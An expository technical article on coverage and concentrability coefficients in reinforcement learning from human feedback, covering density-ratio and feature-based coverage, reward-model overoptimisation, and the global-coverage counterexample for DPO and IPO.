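# Coverage Coefficients in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Global, Local and Single-Policy Conditions

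## Preference learning and the problem of distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people would struggle to define a good answer, but they can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and thousands of such choices are enough to change how a model writes. People choose between answers from an earlier model, but after training, the new model produces different answers that nobody has judged. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch distribution shift. Coverage coefficients, also known as concentrability coefficients, measure how much harm the mismatch can do, and they appear in theorems about how many judgements a training method needs.

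*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early version of the recipe for language models. They showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They fitted a reward model (a network that outputs a score for a response) to these choices, then trained the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the original model. 5,000 comparisons were enough for changes of style, and they used 60,000 for summarisation. They also described the problem that the theory of coverage addresses. If the trained policy differs a lot from the original one, the reward model has to score text from a different distribution than the one it was trained on.

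### The setting and the objective

The theory uses a simplified model in which a prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution and a policy π, which gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible response, picks a whole response y. This is called a contextual bandit, a problem with one context, one action, one payoff and no later consequences. A real language model writes token by token, but each added token changes the text deterministically, so Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider it a reasonable simplification to treat the finished sequence as a single action. The number of possible actions is then finite but enormous, and any dataset will contain only a small fraction of them.

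To collect data, a reference policy π_ref, typically the model after ordinary supervised training, writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks one. The usual assumption about that person is the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a true reward r*(x,y), which no one observes, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 95%. The model cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It is also doubtful when the labels come from many different raters, as they must at scale. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call it an unreasonable assumption in that setting but still adopt it for most of their analysis.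 Most theorems on coverage also rely on it.

Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. The learner searches a class of candidate reward functions for the r̂ that maximises the sum of log σ(r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding an amount to r̂ that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Comparisons can therefore at best determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect which policy is best.

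The policy should earn high reward and stay near π_ref. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over prompts and over responses from π, and KL(π‖π_ref) is the average, over those same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Notation varies a good deal here. Some papers write η for β, others write η for 1/β.) During training the learner puts r̂ in place of r*, since r* is unknown.

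This objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. For a given prompt and any reward r, the quantity that π averages is r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Write Z(x) for the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

which is a proper probability distribution because Z(x) makes it add up to one. Substituting, the objective for that prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. So π* is the unique maximiser. It reweights the reference policy exponentially in the reward, and β decides how violently: an advantage of 1 in reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

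Two-stage RLHF approaches this solution by trial. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise the score minus the penalty. Summing over all responses to get Z(x) would be far too expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the sampling and the sum. They solved the formula for the reward:

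r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average over the dataset of

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

Training requires no separate reward model and no samples from the policy. The derivation requires π_ref to give every response positive probability.

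In theory, PPO and DPO lead to the same solution. Swamy and colleagues prove this for the case where the reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of rewards, the optimisation is perfect, and the policy class contains the solutions. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The methods also differ in whether they can measure the KL penalty, which is an average over responses from π and so requires samples from π. Only PPO has these samples, which matters when π_ref covers the responses poorly.

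### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose the reward model is accurate on average over responses from π_ref. What follows for responses from some other policy π? Let e(x,y)² be the squared error of the reward model on one response. For a fixed prompt, multiplying and dividing by π_ref gives

E_π[e²] = Σ π(y|x)·e² = Σ π_ref(y|x)·(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·e² ≤ max(π/π_ref)·E_ref[e²],

where E_ref is the average over responses from π_ref. The inequality replaces each ratio by the largest one, which is legitimate because a squared error is never negative. Averaging over prompts, with the maximum now over prompts as well, changes nothing else. Almost every result about coverage contains some version of this change-of-measure step, and the various coefficients are different ways of bounding the ratio, or something gentler in its place. With comparisons the relevant error is that of a reward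 difference between two responses. If both responses come from new policies, two ratios multiply, and the worst-case factor on the squared error is the square of the largest ratio. Song and colleagues' proof for DPO has this form. Taking a square root at the end brings the factor back to a single power.

An example with one prompt and two responses illustrates the inequality. Let π_ref choose A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. Among 100 pairs from π_ref, only about two will compare A with B. Almost all the others compare A with itself and give no information about the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers B in 27% of mixed pairs, so with two such pairs there is a 7% chance that both labels favour B. Suppose this happens and, for simplicity, that the learner already knows A's reward and allows B any score from 0 to 2. The best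 fit then gives B a score of 2, the maximum allowed.

The reward model looks good on the data, with an expected squared error of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 under π_ref. Optimising against it with β = 0.1 multiplies B's odds by 22,000, because B has an apparent advantage of 1. The new policy chooses B 99.55% of the time, which raises the expected squared error to 3.98, almost a hundred times larger, and lowers the true average reward from 0.99 to less than 0.005. The change-of-measure bound holds with equality because the reward model errs only on B, the response whose probability grew the most, with a ratio π/π_ref of 99.55. With β = 1, the same reward model does little damage. The new policy picks B only 2.7% of the time, the squared error rises to 0.11, and the true reward is still 0.97.

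The example also shows that bad luck and optimisation work together. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, split the loss into its parts. If π̂ maximises the penalised objective for the learned reward r̂, and π* maximises it for the true one, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The first term is large if the reward model underestimates the reward of the ideal policy's responses, and the second is large if it overestimates the reward of the learned policy's responses. Data that cover the ideal policy well keep the first term small, but the second depends on the learned policy, which training moves towards responses with high estimated rewards, including those whose estimates are high by mistake. Xiong and colleagues also point out that the policy π̂ and the error r̂ − r* come from the same dataset, so an analyst cannot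 treat them as independent.

Experiments show this pattern too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard reference, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, so that the true reward was available for comparison. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the fitted reward model's score kept rising. A KL penalty allowed a higher fitted score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold reward there.

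How far a policy can safely move ought to depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if rewards are independent Gaussian draws, the best of N draws beats the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. A KL budget of K separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. In the paper's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 labels for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Under this law, ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL. The theoretical model treats each response's reward as unrelated to every other's, but actual reward models generalise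 between similar responses, and some coverage coefficients are designed to account for this.

### Two meanings of "online"

One remedy for distribution shift is to collect new data as the policy changes. Researchers call this online training, but they use the term for two different procedures.

Song and colleagues use "online RLHF" to mean that the current policy generates new responses and a fixed reward model, fitted once to the old comparisons, scores them. Standard PPO works this way. *Humanline* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes this setup, with feedback from either a learned reward model or a checker that knows the right answer. Ziegler and colleagues used "online" for runs in which people also kept labelling samples from the current policy, and the researchers refitted the reward model 19 times during training. Xiong and colleagues study the same process in batches and note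 that some developers repeated it weekly. In Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, each round of DPO also uses new preference labels on the current model's responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes a version that refits the reward after every labelled observation but still measures the KL penalty against the original π_ref.

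Swamy and colleagues observe that sampling from the policy and scoring with a fixed reward model adds no information about what people prefer. In the two-response example, PPO could sample B a million times and r̂ would score it 2 every time. Fresh responses do let the learner measure the KL penalty and keep the policy close to π_ref. Fresh labels can also correct the error in r̂ if the pairs are informative. Two responses from the new policy would nearly always both be B, but pairing one response from the new policy with one from π_ref compares A with B 98.6% of the time. Xiong and colleagues analyse an algorithm that pairs responses this way.

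Whether new labels are worth collecting depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with and without them. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with new labels 71% of the time. On the two style tasks, the splits were 50–50 and 52–48, so the new labels made almost no difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists the need for preference data on the model's own generations as one of the two main challenges in collecting preference data.

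### Reading a sample-complexity bound

Theorists compare these procedures by their sample complexity, the number of labelled examples that guarantees a good policy. A typical upper bound guarantees that, for every problem satisfying the assumptions, n examples are enough for the learned policy to fall at most ε short of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The size of n depends on ε, δ, the richness of the class of reward functions, and coverage. The δ allows for bad luck, as in the example where both informative labels were misleading. It also matters whether ε includes the KL penalty, since a policy can be close to optimal with the penalty but not without it, or vice versa.

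For a well-behaved reward class, the squared error of the fitted reward under π_ref shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Coverage matters because a change of measure bounds the squared error under a new policy by this error times the largest ratio of the new policy's probabilities to those of π_ref. If that ratio is 100, the bound is 100 times larger, and by this argument it takes 100 times as many comparisons to bring it back down. More careful arguments can sometimes give much better bounds.

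Lower bounds on the data required are worst-case results. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that for any algorithm there is a problem on which it needs at least a certain number of rounds to come within ε of the best policy on the KL-penalized objective. Kim and colleagues likewise construct a hard case for offline learning, in which the starting policy hardly ever produces some responses and the target policy uses all responses about equally. Such theorems rule out a better guarantee that holds for every problem, but they do not predict how many labels a particular language model will need. In the example, the same poor coverage would have done no harm if the two mixed pairs had come out for A.

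## How coverage is measured: density ratios and feature-based coefficients

The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) in the change-of-measure step is a special case of an older quantity that reinforcement-learning theorists devised for agents that move through a sequence of states, such as robots or game-playing programs. In that setting, a policy affects both the agent's actions and the states it reaches, so data from one policy may be of little use for judging another that visits different states.

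### From state visits to whole responses

Kakade and Langford (2002) studied a learner that can start from an exploratory distribution over states as well as from the usual starting point. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, calls this set-up the μ-resets protocol. Kakade and Langford's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest ratio, across states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the exploratory distribution supplies it. Munos (2003) used similar ratios to bound the errors that build up in approximate policy iteration, and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) did so for learning from a finite sample. Song and colleagues credit the 2008 paper with global coverage, the strongest form of the condition, which limits the ratio for every policy. Chen and Jiang (2019) also worked with a condition on all policies. Rashidinejad and colleagues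 (2021) then introduced a coefficient that concerns only the best policy.

The modern definition uses occupancies. The occupancy d^π(s,a) is the share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. Let d_b(s,a) be the share of the same pair in the data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the single-policy concentrability coefficient as

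C* = max over (s,a) of d^π*(s,a) / d_b(s,a),

where π* is the best policy and 0/0 counts as 0. The all-policy coefficient takes the maximum over policies too.

The two coefficients can differ enormously. In a problem with one state and ten actions, where the best policy always picks the same action, both coefficients are 10 if each action makes up a tenth of the data. If the data come from the best policy itself, C* falls to 1, its lowest possible value, while the all-policy coefficient is infinite because the data contain no examples of the other nine actions. Chen and colleagues point out that when the data are this close to expert behaviour, imitating that behaviour may be enough.

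In problems with many steps, a small coefficient does not guarantee efficient learning. Chen and Jiang conjectured, and Foster and colleagues proved in 2021, that offline learning can be infeasible even when concentrability is bounded and the learner's class of value functions (predictions of future reward) contains the correct one. In the worst case, the number of samples needed still grows with the number of states, or exponentially in some other parameter. Li showed in August 2026 that the problem remains even if the learner can restart from an exploratory distribution. In Li's construction, the all-policy coefficient is at most 4, each step offers two actions, and the learner has a list of policies that includes the best one. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the list needs a number of attempts exponential in the number of steps, H, to come within 1/8 of the best.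 Almost every state the learner meets is new to it, so it cannot tell which kind of state it has reached, and the rewards are informative only after a long run of correct guesses. A stricter condition, which limits the ratio for every single transition, reduces the exponent from H to √H.

These obstacles vanish when a whole response counts as one action, because no later state depends on it. The occupancy of a prompt and response is then ρ(x)π(y|x), where ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt, and its share of the data is ρ(x)π_ref(y|x). If the prompts come from the same distribution in both cases, ρ(x) cancels and only the ratio of response probabilities is left:

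C_glo = max over π, x and y of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

C* = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

Between them lies a local coefficient, which considers only policies within a given KL distance of π_ref.

If every policy is allowed, C_glo is at least as large as the number of possible responses. Some response must have a probability under π_ref no greater than one divided by that number, and one of the policies always gives that response. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, C_glo is at least about 10^470, which makes any bound that contains it too loose to be useful. C* is much smaller when the objective includes a KL penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that C* cannot exceed e^(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1. This follows from the formula for π*, because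 Z(x) is then at least 1. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000.

### Maximum and average ratios

Whole-response ratios grow quickly with length because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token ratios also multiply. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times as likely. Treating the tokens as separate steps would not prevent this growth, since each partial text can be reached by only one path and its occupancy ratio is therefore the product of the token ratios up to that point.

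The maximum can be a misleading summary of such a distribution. Suppose π_ref chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 100 positions, and the trained policy chooses the first token 55% of the time. The largest token ratio is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, so the largest response ratio is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. But that ratio belongs to the response with the first token at every position, which the trained policy generates about once in 10^26 attempts.

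An alternative is to average the ratio over the responses that the policy actually gives:

E_π[π/π_ref] = Σ π²/π_ref = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average under π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)². Expanding the square gives the identity. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues defines χ² as half of this, so constants do not carry over directly. In the example with 100 tokens, the average ratio per token is 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01. Because the positions are independent, the averages multiply, and the whole response has an average ratio of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, which is less than 1/5,000 of the maximum.

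The average ratio enters the bounds through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the reward model's error e,

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_ref[e²]).

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) call √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient and use it to bound the difference between the objectives under the learned and true rewards. The KL penalty is the same in both objectives, so it cancels. For the 100-token policy, the coefficient multiplies the average error by 1.6, while using the maximum ratio would multiply the same error by √13,800, or about 117.

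The χ² bound gives a weaker guarantee than the maximum-ratio bound, because it controls the average error under the new policy rather than the average *squared* error. If the errors are concentrated on a few rare responses, the average squared error can grow by a factor much larger than 1 + χ². Zhao and colleagues' sharper 2024 analysis of KL-penalised learning bounds the loss by an average squared error, so the χ² coefficient cannot simply replace the maximum ratio there.

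The average ratio is not always much smaller than the maximum. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the new policy at β = 0.1 almost always chose B, so the average was 99.1, close to the maximum of 99.6. At β = 1, the average was 1.03 and the maximum was 2.7. The average is well below the maximum when the new policy rarely gives the responses with extreme ratios, but not when it almost always gives one of them.

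### When the prompts change too

So far the prompts have cancelled because the labelled data and the deployed model share the same distribution of prompts. In practice the prompts that labellers see may differ from those that users later write. Tang and colleagues therefore compare the joint distributions of prompts and responses, and show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors. The prompt factor is

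C_prompt = √(E_label[(ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))²]),

where ρ is the distribution of prompts in use, ρ_label is their distribution in the labelled data, and the average is over labelled prompts. The policy factor is √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) for the worst prompt.

Suppose that 90% of the labelled prompts are conversation and 10% are programming, while users send equal numbers of each. The square of the prompt factor is 0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1 = 2.78, so the factor is 1.67. The bound on the reward error would then be 1.67 times as large, even if training had left the model's responses unchanged. If the squared error on the data shrinks as 1/n, making up for this would take 2.8 times as many labels. If the labelled data contained no programming prompts, the factor would be infinite.

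A large prompt factor is a reason to label different prompts, and keeping the policy closer to π_ref does not reduce it. A large policy factor is a reason to collect comparisons of newer responses or to limit how far the policy moves. The effect of either factor on the reward error is harder to measure, because the bound also contains the reward model's squared error against the true reward, which comparisons do not directly reveal.

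### Feature-based coverage

Density ratios take no account of generalisation. They treat an unseen response as uncovered even if it is a paraphrase of one in the data. Zhao and colleagues use a coefficient, D², that depends on the class of candidate reward functions as well as on the data. It is the smallest number for which

(r′(x,y) − r(x,y))² ≤ D² · E_ref[(r′ − r)²]

holds for every prompt and response and every two candidates r and r′. If two candidates agree on the data, a small D² means that they must also nearly agree on every other response.

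The definition implies an error bound when the true reward r* belongs to the class. Taking the fitted reward r̂ and r* as the two candidates shows that the squared error on any response, whatever policy chose it, is at most D² times the average squared error on the data. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues also defines a coefficient for each response, D²(x,y). The overall D² is the largest of these values, and a single-policy version averages them over responses from π*.

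In the linear case there is an explicit formula. Suppose that r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a vector of d numbers describing the response, its features, and θ contains the weights. Let Σ = E_ref[φφᵀ] be the d × d matrix that records how much the data vary in each direction of feature space. For two candidates whose weights differ by u, the disagreement on one response, relative to the data, is (uᵀφ)²/(uᵀΣu). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is never more than

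φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

and u = Σ⁻¹φ attains it. So D²(x,y) = φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, provided the class contains candidates that differ in this direction. The value is large for a response whose features point in a direction that the data hardly contain. It also has a familiar statistical meaning. With n rated examples, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ/n is the variance of a least-squares prediction for that response, apart from a factor for the noise in the ratings.

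The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the data is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is d, so its maximum, D², is at least d. A classical result on the optimal design of experiments shows that for a single prompt, some distribution over responses reaches this minimum. Zhao and colleagues therefore state that a suitable reference policy has D² = O(d). This bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, so a reward class with 20 features can have D² = 20 even when C_glo is 10^470.

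With many prompts, achieving this result would require the designer to choose the prompts as well as the responses. A prompt that occurs 1% of the time and has its own feature direction makes D² at least 100, however π_ref answers it. Supervised training also teaches a reference policy to imitate good answers, not to be an optimal design, and the features of those answers may all point in similar directions.

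This version of D² assumes that people give each response a score. With comparisons, two candidates that differ only by a constant for each prompt should count as agreeing. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by subtracting an offset b(x) from the disagreement and replacing the average squared disagreement with its variance under π_ref, averaged over prompts. The variance is the natural measure here because it is half the average squared disagreement about the *difference* in reward between two independent responses. In the linear case they take the offset to be the average disagreement for the prompt. The formula keeps its shape, with every feature vector measured from the average for its prompt:

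(φ − E_ref[φ])ᵀ Σ̃⁻¹ (φ − E_ref[φ]),

where Σ̃ is the covariance matrix of these centred features.

### An unseen response that the data still cover

An example by Song and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of coefficient can differ. One prompt has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, but the data come from a different distribution that contains only y₁ and y₂, split evenly in this version of the example. Any policy that can produce y₃ therefore has an infinite density ratio against the data.

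For absolute ratings, the features yield

Σ = [5/8, 1/8; 1/8, 1/8] and Σ⁻¹ = [2, −2; −2, 10],

with rows separated by semicolons. So D² is 2 at y₁ and y₂, and 10 at y₃. The same answer follows without matrices. The features of y₃ equal twice those of y₂ minus those of y₁, so if two candidate rewards disagree by a on y₁ and by b on y₂, they must disagree by 2b − a on y₃. The square of 2b − a is at most 5(a² + b²), which is ten times the average squared disagreement on the data, (a² + b²)/2. Errors grow in the extrapolation, but only by a known amount. Data split between y₁ and y₃ would reduce the largest value to 2, the minimum for two features.

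With preferences, the centred disagreement on y₃ is 2b − a − (a + b)/2, or 1.5(b − a). Its square is 2.25(b − a)², and the variance on the data is (b − a)²/4, so D² at y₃ is 9. (The centred covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse here, because the features of every response add up to one. Raising both weights equally shifts all rewards by the same amount, which no comparison could detect, and a pseudo-inverse gives the same 9.)

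The example also explains the puzzling observation that DPO training lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Let the true reward weights be (1, 10). (The published example uses (10, 1), but that makes y₁ the best response, and the conclusion needs it to be y₃.) The rewards are then 1 for y₁, 5.5 for y₂ and 10 for y₃. Raters comparing y₁ and y₂ prefer y₂ about 99% of the time, and with enough comparisons DPO learns that the reward for y₂ is higher by 4.5.

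Song and colleagues also let the policy's log-probabilities be linear in the features, apart from the normalising constant. The reward implied by a DPO policy, β log(π/π_ref), is therefore linear too, so a gap of 4.5 between y₁ and y₂ requires the same gap between y₂ and y₃. With β = 5, each step along the line multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or 2.46. The probabilities move from 1/3 each to 10.5% for y₁, 25.9% for y₂ and 63.6% for y₃. Although y₂ won nearly all its comparisons, it becomes less likely because y₃ is even better and gains probability at its expense. This happens at any value of β. If each step multiplies the odds by t, the probability of y₂ is t/(1 + t + t²), which is below 1/3 unless t = 1.

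Song and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Under both DPO and an online method with a fitted reward model, the probability of the preferred responses fell and that of the best response rose. In a second simulation, they trained DPO on 10,000 comparisons among half of 500 responses that shared no features. The average probability of the unseen responses still rose, although the data contained no information about their quality. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall either when a method extrapolates correctly or when it drifts towards arbitrary responses.

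Even in the first case, success depends on the linear model being correct. If y₃ were a terrible response with the features (0, 1), the comparisons between y₁ and y₂ would be unchanged, D² would still be 9, and DPO would still promote y₃. The coefficient measures how much candidate rewards within the class can disagree, so it gives no guarantee when the true reward lies outside the class.

### Why neither coefficient bounds the other

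Unlike in this example, D² is often larger than the density ratio. If responses share no features and every combination of rewards is possible, D²(x,y) equals 1/(ρ(x)π_ref(y|x)), the inverse of the pair's probability in the data. The density ratio has π(y|x) in its numerator and no ρ(x) in its denominator, so it can be much smaller.

The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues contains a construction for each direction. To illustrate the first with numbers, suppose there are 101 unrelated responses. The reference policy π_ref gives one of them 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 100. Half of those 100 have a reward of 1, and the other 51 responses have a reward of 0. With β = 0.34, the target policy π* gives the good responses half the time in total, which makes each of them ten times as likely as under π_ref, so C* = 10. But each good response has a probability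 of 0.001 under π_ref, so its D² is 1,000, and the average of D² over responses from π* is about 527.

The discrepancy comes from whether the worst case is taken before or after averaging over responses. A density ratio applies to one error function across all responses. D²(x,y) uses a separate worst-case error function for each response, so averaging it adds up errors that could not all occur together. For example, a reward model's entire error can fall on the first good response or on the second, but not on both.

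An example of the opposite case has three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and true weights (1, 1). The reference policy π_ref gives the third response 0.1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The third has the highest reward, 2, and at β = 0.145 the target policy gives it half the time, so its density ratio and C* are both 500. But its reward is the sum of the other two rewards, which the data determine well, so D² is only about 4 at the third response and averages about 3 over the target policy.

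Which coefficient gives the better guarantee depends on how much the reward class lets the learner infer about one response from others. A richer class never makes D² smaller, because it contains more pairs of candidate reward functions that could disagree. The density ratio does not depend on the reward class, and for a given response it is easy to compute from the two models' log-probabilities. D² has no exact formula for neural networks, so researchers use heuristic approximations.

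## Global coverage and offline methods such as DPO

Global coverage limits the density ratio even for poor policies, but Song and colleagues argue that offline methods such as DPO need a condition this strong. They prove a guarantee for DPO under global coverage, then construct cases without global coverage in which the guarantee fails completely. It fails because DPO's loss only involves responses that appear in the data, so it does not directly constrain the policy on other responses.

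### The guarantee and its proof

Any policy π that DPO might return implies a reward r̂, for which π is the best policy on the KL-penalised objective. Song and colleagues assume that the implied reward is accurate on average over responses from the reference policy:

E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ ε_dpo.

This assumption is deliberately generous, so that poor reward learning cannot explain a later failure. It requires even the constant for each prompt to be right, although comparisons cannot determine that constant.

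Under global coverage, their theorem bounds the loss on the KL-penalised objective, J(π*) − J(π_dpo), by a constant times C_glo·√ε_dpo. The proof is short. Let Δ = r* − r̂ be the error of the implied reward. Since π_dpo is the best policy for r̂, the loss is at most the average of Δ(x,y₁) − Δ(x,y₂), where y₁ comes from π* and y₂ from π_dpo. An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so the next step replaces the difference by its square under a root. A change of measure for each of the two responses then turns this into an average over pairs from π_ref, at the cost of a factor C_glo². For two independent responses from π_ref, the average squared difference is at most 2ε_dpo, which gives

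J(π*) − J(π_dpo) ≤ C_glo·√(2ε_dpo).

If ε_dpo shrinks in proportion to 1/n, it takes four times as many comparisons to halve the loss, or to keep the loss the same when C_glo doubles. The constant in the 1/n rate grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which is awkward for DPO because its implied reward has no natural limit.

A small change to the proof improves the dependence on C_glo. The errors under π* and under π_dpo can have separate bounds, after subtracting from Δ its average under π_ref for each prompt (the subtraction cancels between the two). The result is

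J(π*) − J(π_dpo) ≤ (√C* + √C_glo)·√ε_dpo,

so the number of comparisons grows with C_glo instead of its square. This is still hopeless for language models, but it locates the problem. The target policy only contributes C*. The global coefficient comes in because nobody knows beforehand which policy DPO will return.

### A policy that fits the data and fails

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Let β = 1 and π_ref = (½, ½, 0), and let the true rewards of y₁ and y₂ be ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The optimal policy is then π* = (0.75, 0.25, 0). It gives y₃ zero probability whatever its reward, because putting any probability on a response that π_ref never produces makes the KL penalty infinite.

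Suppose that the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.1. Their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), falling to 0.679 and 0.226, and the remaining 0.095 goes to y₃. The squared reward error on the data is only 0.01, but the KL divergence from π_ref is infinite, so J(π) = −∞. The same construction works for any positive ε_dpo. Unlike earlier constructions of this kind, it requires neither arbitrarily large reward errors nor raters who always agree.

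The DPO loss is even more permissive than the accuracy assumption. It depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), which is still 3 to 1, so the failing policy minimises the expected loss exactly. So does (0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99), which almost always gives y₃. More comparisons of y₁ with y₂ would not help. Xiong and colleagues noted in 2023 that the policy can be arbitrary wherever the data distribution is zero. *C2-DPO* (2025) similarly points out that each comparison involves two unknown probabilities but minimising the loss gives only one equation, so both probabilities can rise, or both fall, without changing the loss.

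Song and colleagues prove the same result for identity preference optimisation (IPO), an offline method that replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. IPO's expected loss is smallest when log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), measured relative to π_ref, equals (p − ½)/β, where p is the probability that raters prefer y₁. (The published proof has p/β, an error that does not affect the argument.) Here p = 0.75, so IPO makes y₁ about 1.28 times as likely as y₂. It does not determine their combined probability, so y₃ can take the rest. The proof assumes that IPO minimises its expected loss exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data causes the failure.

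The infinite loss comes entirely from the KL penalty. If the true reward of y₃ is −1, the average reward falls from 0.131 under π* to 0.023 under the first failing policy and to −0.99 under the policy that gives y₃ 99% of the time. If the reward of y₃ is 2, the average reward under the first failing policy rises to 0.309. Measuring performance without the penalty makes the loss finite, but the unseen response can still lower the average reward.

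### What "necessary" means here

Later papers have repeated the result in two forms. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that offline contrastive methods "require global coverage for convergence to the optimal policy". Kim and colleagues make the more careful claim that global coverage is necessary to convert a small loss under the reference policy into a performance guarantee. The proof supports only the second claim. It shows that some policy satisfies the accuracy assumption and still fails, so that assumption alone cannot guarantee performance. It does not establish whether training would ever produce such a policy.

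It helps to repeat the example with a tiny probability in place of the zero. Let π_ref(y₃) = 10⁻⁶, with the rest split evenly, and let the true reward of y₃ be −1. The policy (0.679, 0.226, 0.095) now implies an absurd reward of 11.5 for y₃, but an error that has a weight of one in a million hardly shows, and the squared error on the data rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0102. The contribution of y₃ to the KL divergence is

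0.095 × log(0.095/10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.1,

and the total loss on the penalised objective is also about 1.1. That is bad, but finite. The theorem's bound, with C_glo = 10⁶, is about 140,000, and the version with separate bounds gives about 100.

With finitely many responses, C_glo is infinite exactly when π_ref gives some response zero probability. If every response has positive probability, no policy can have a KL divergence above log C_glo, which is 13.8 for C_glo = 10⁶. The negative result therefore shows that DPO's guarantee needs π_ref to have full support, but not that the loss or the number of labels must grow in proportion to C_glo.

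A standard language model gives every token nonzero probability, so it has full support. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the KL divergence from the reference policy after DPO was large but finite, at 45 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69 for the one with 2.8 billion.

Even when π_ref has full support, some responses may not appear in the data. In the modified example, there is an 82% chance that none of 100,000 comparisons includes y₃. If none does, the loss does not determine how much probability the policy gives y₃, just as when π_ref(y₃) was zero. Infinitely many comparisons would identify π*, but a realistic number will probably leave this ambiguity.

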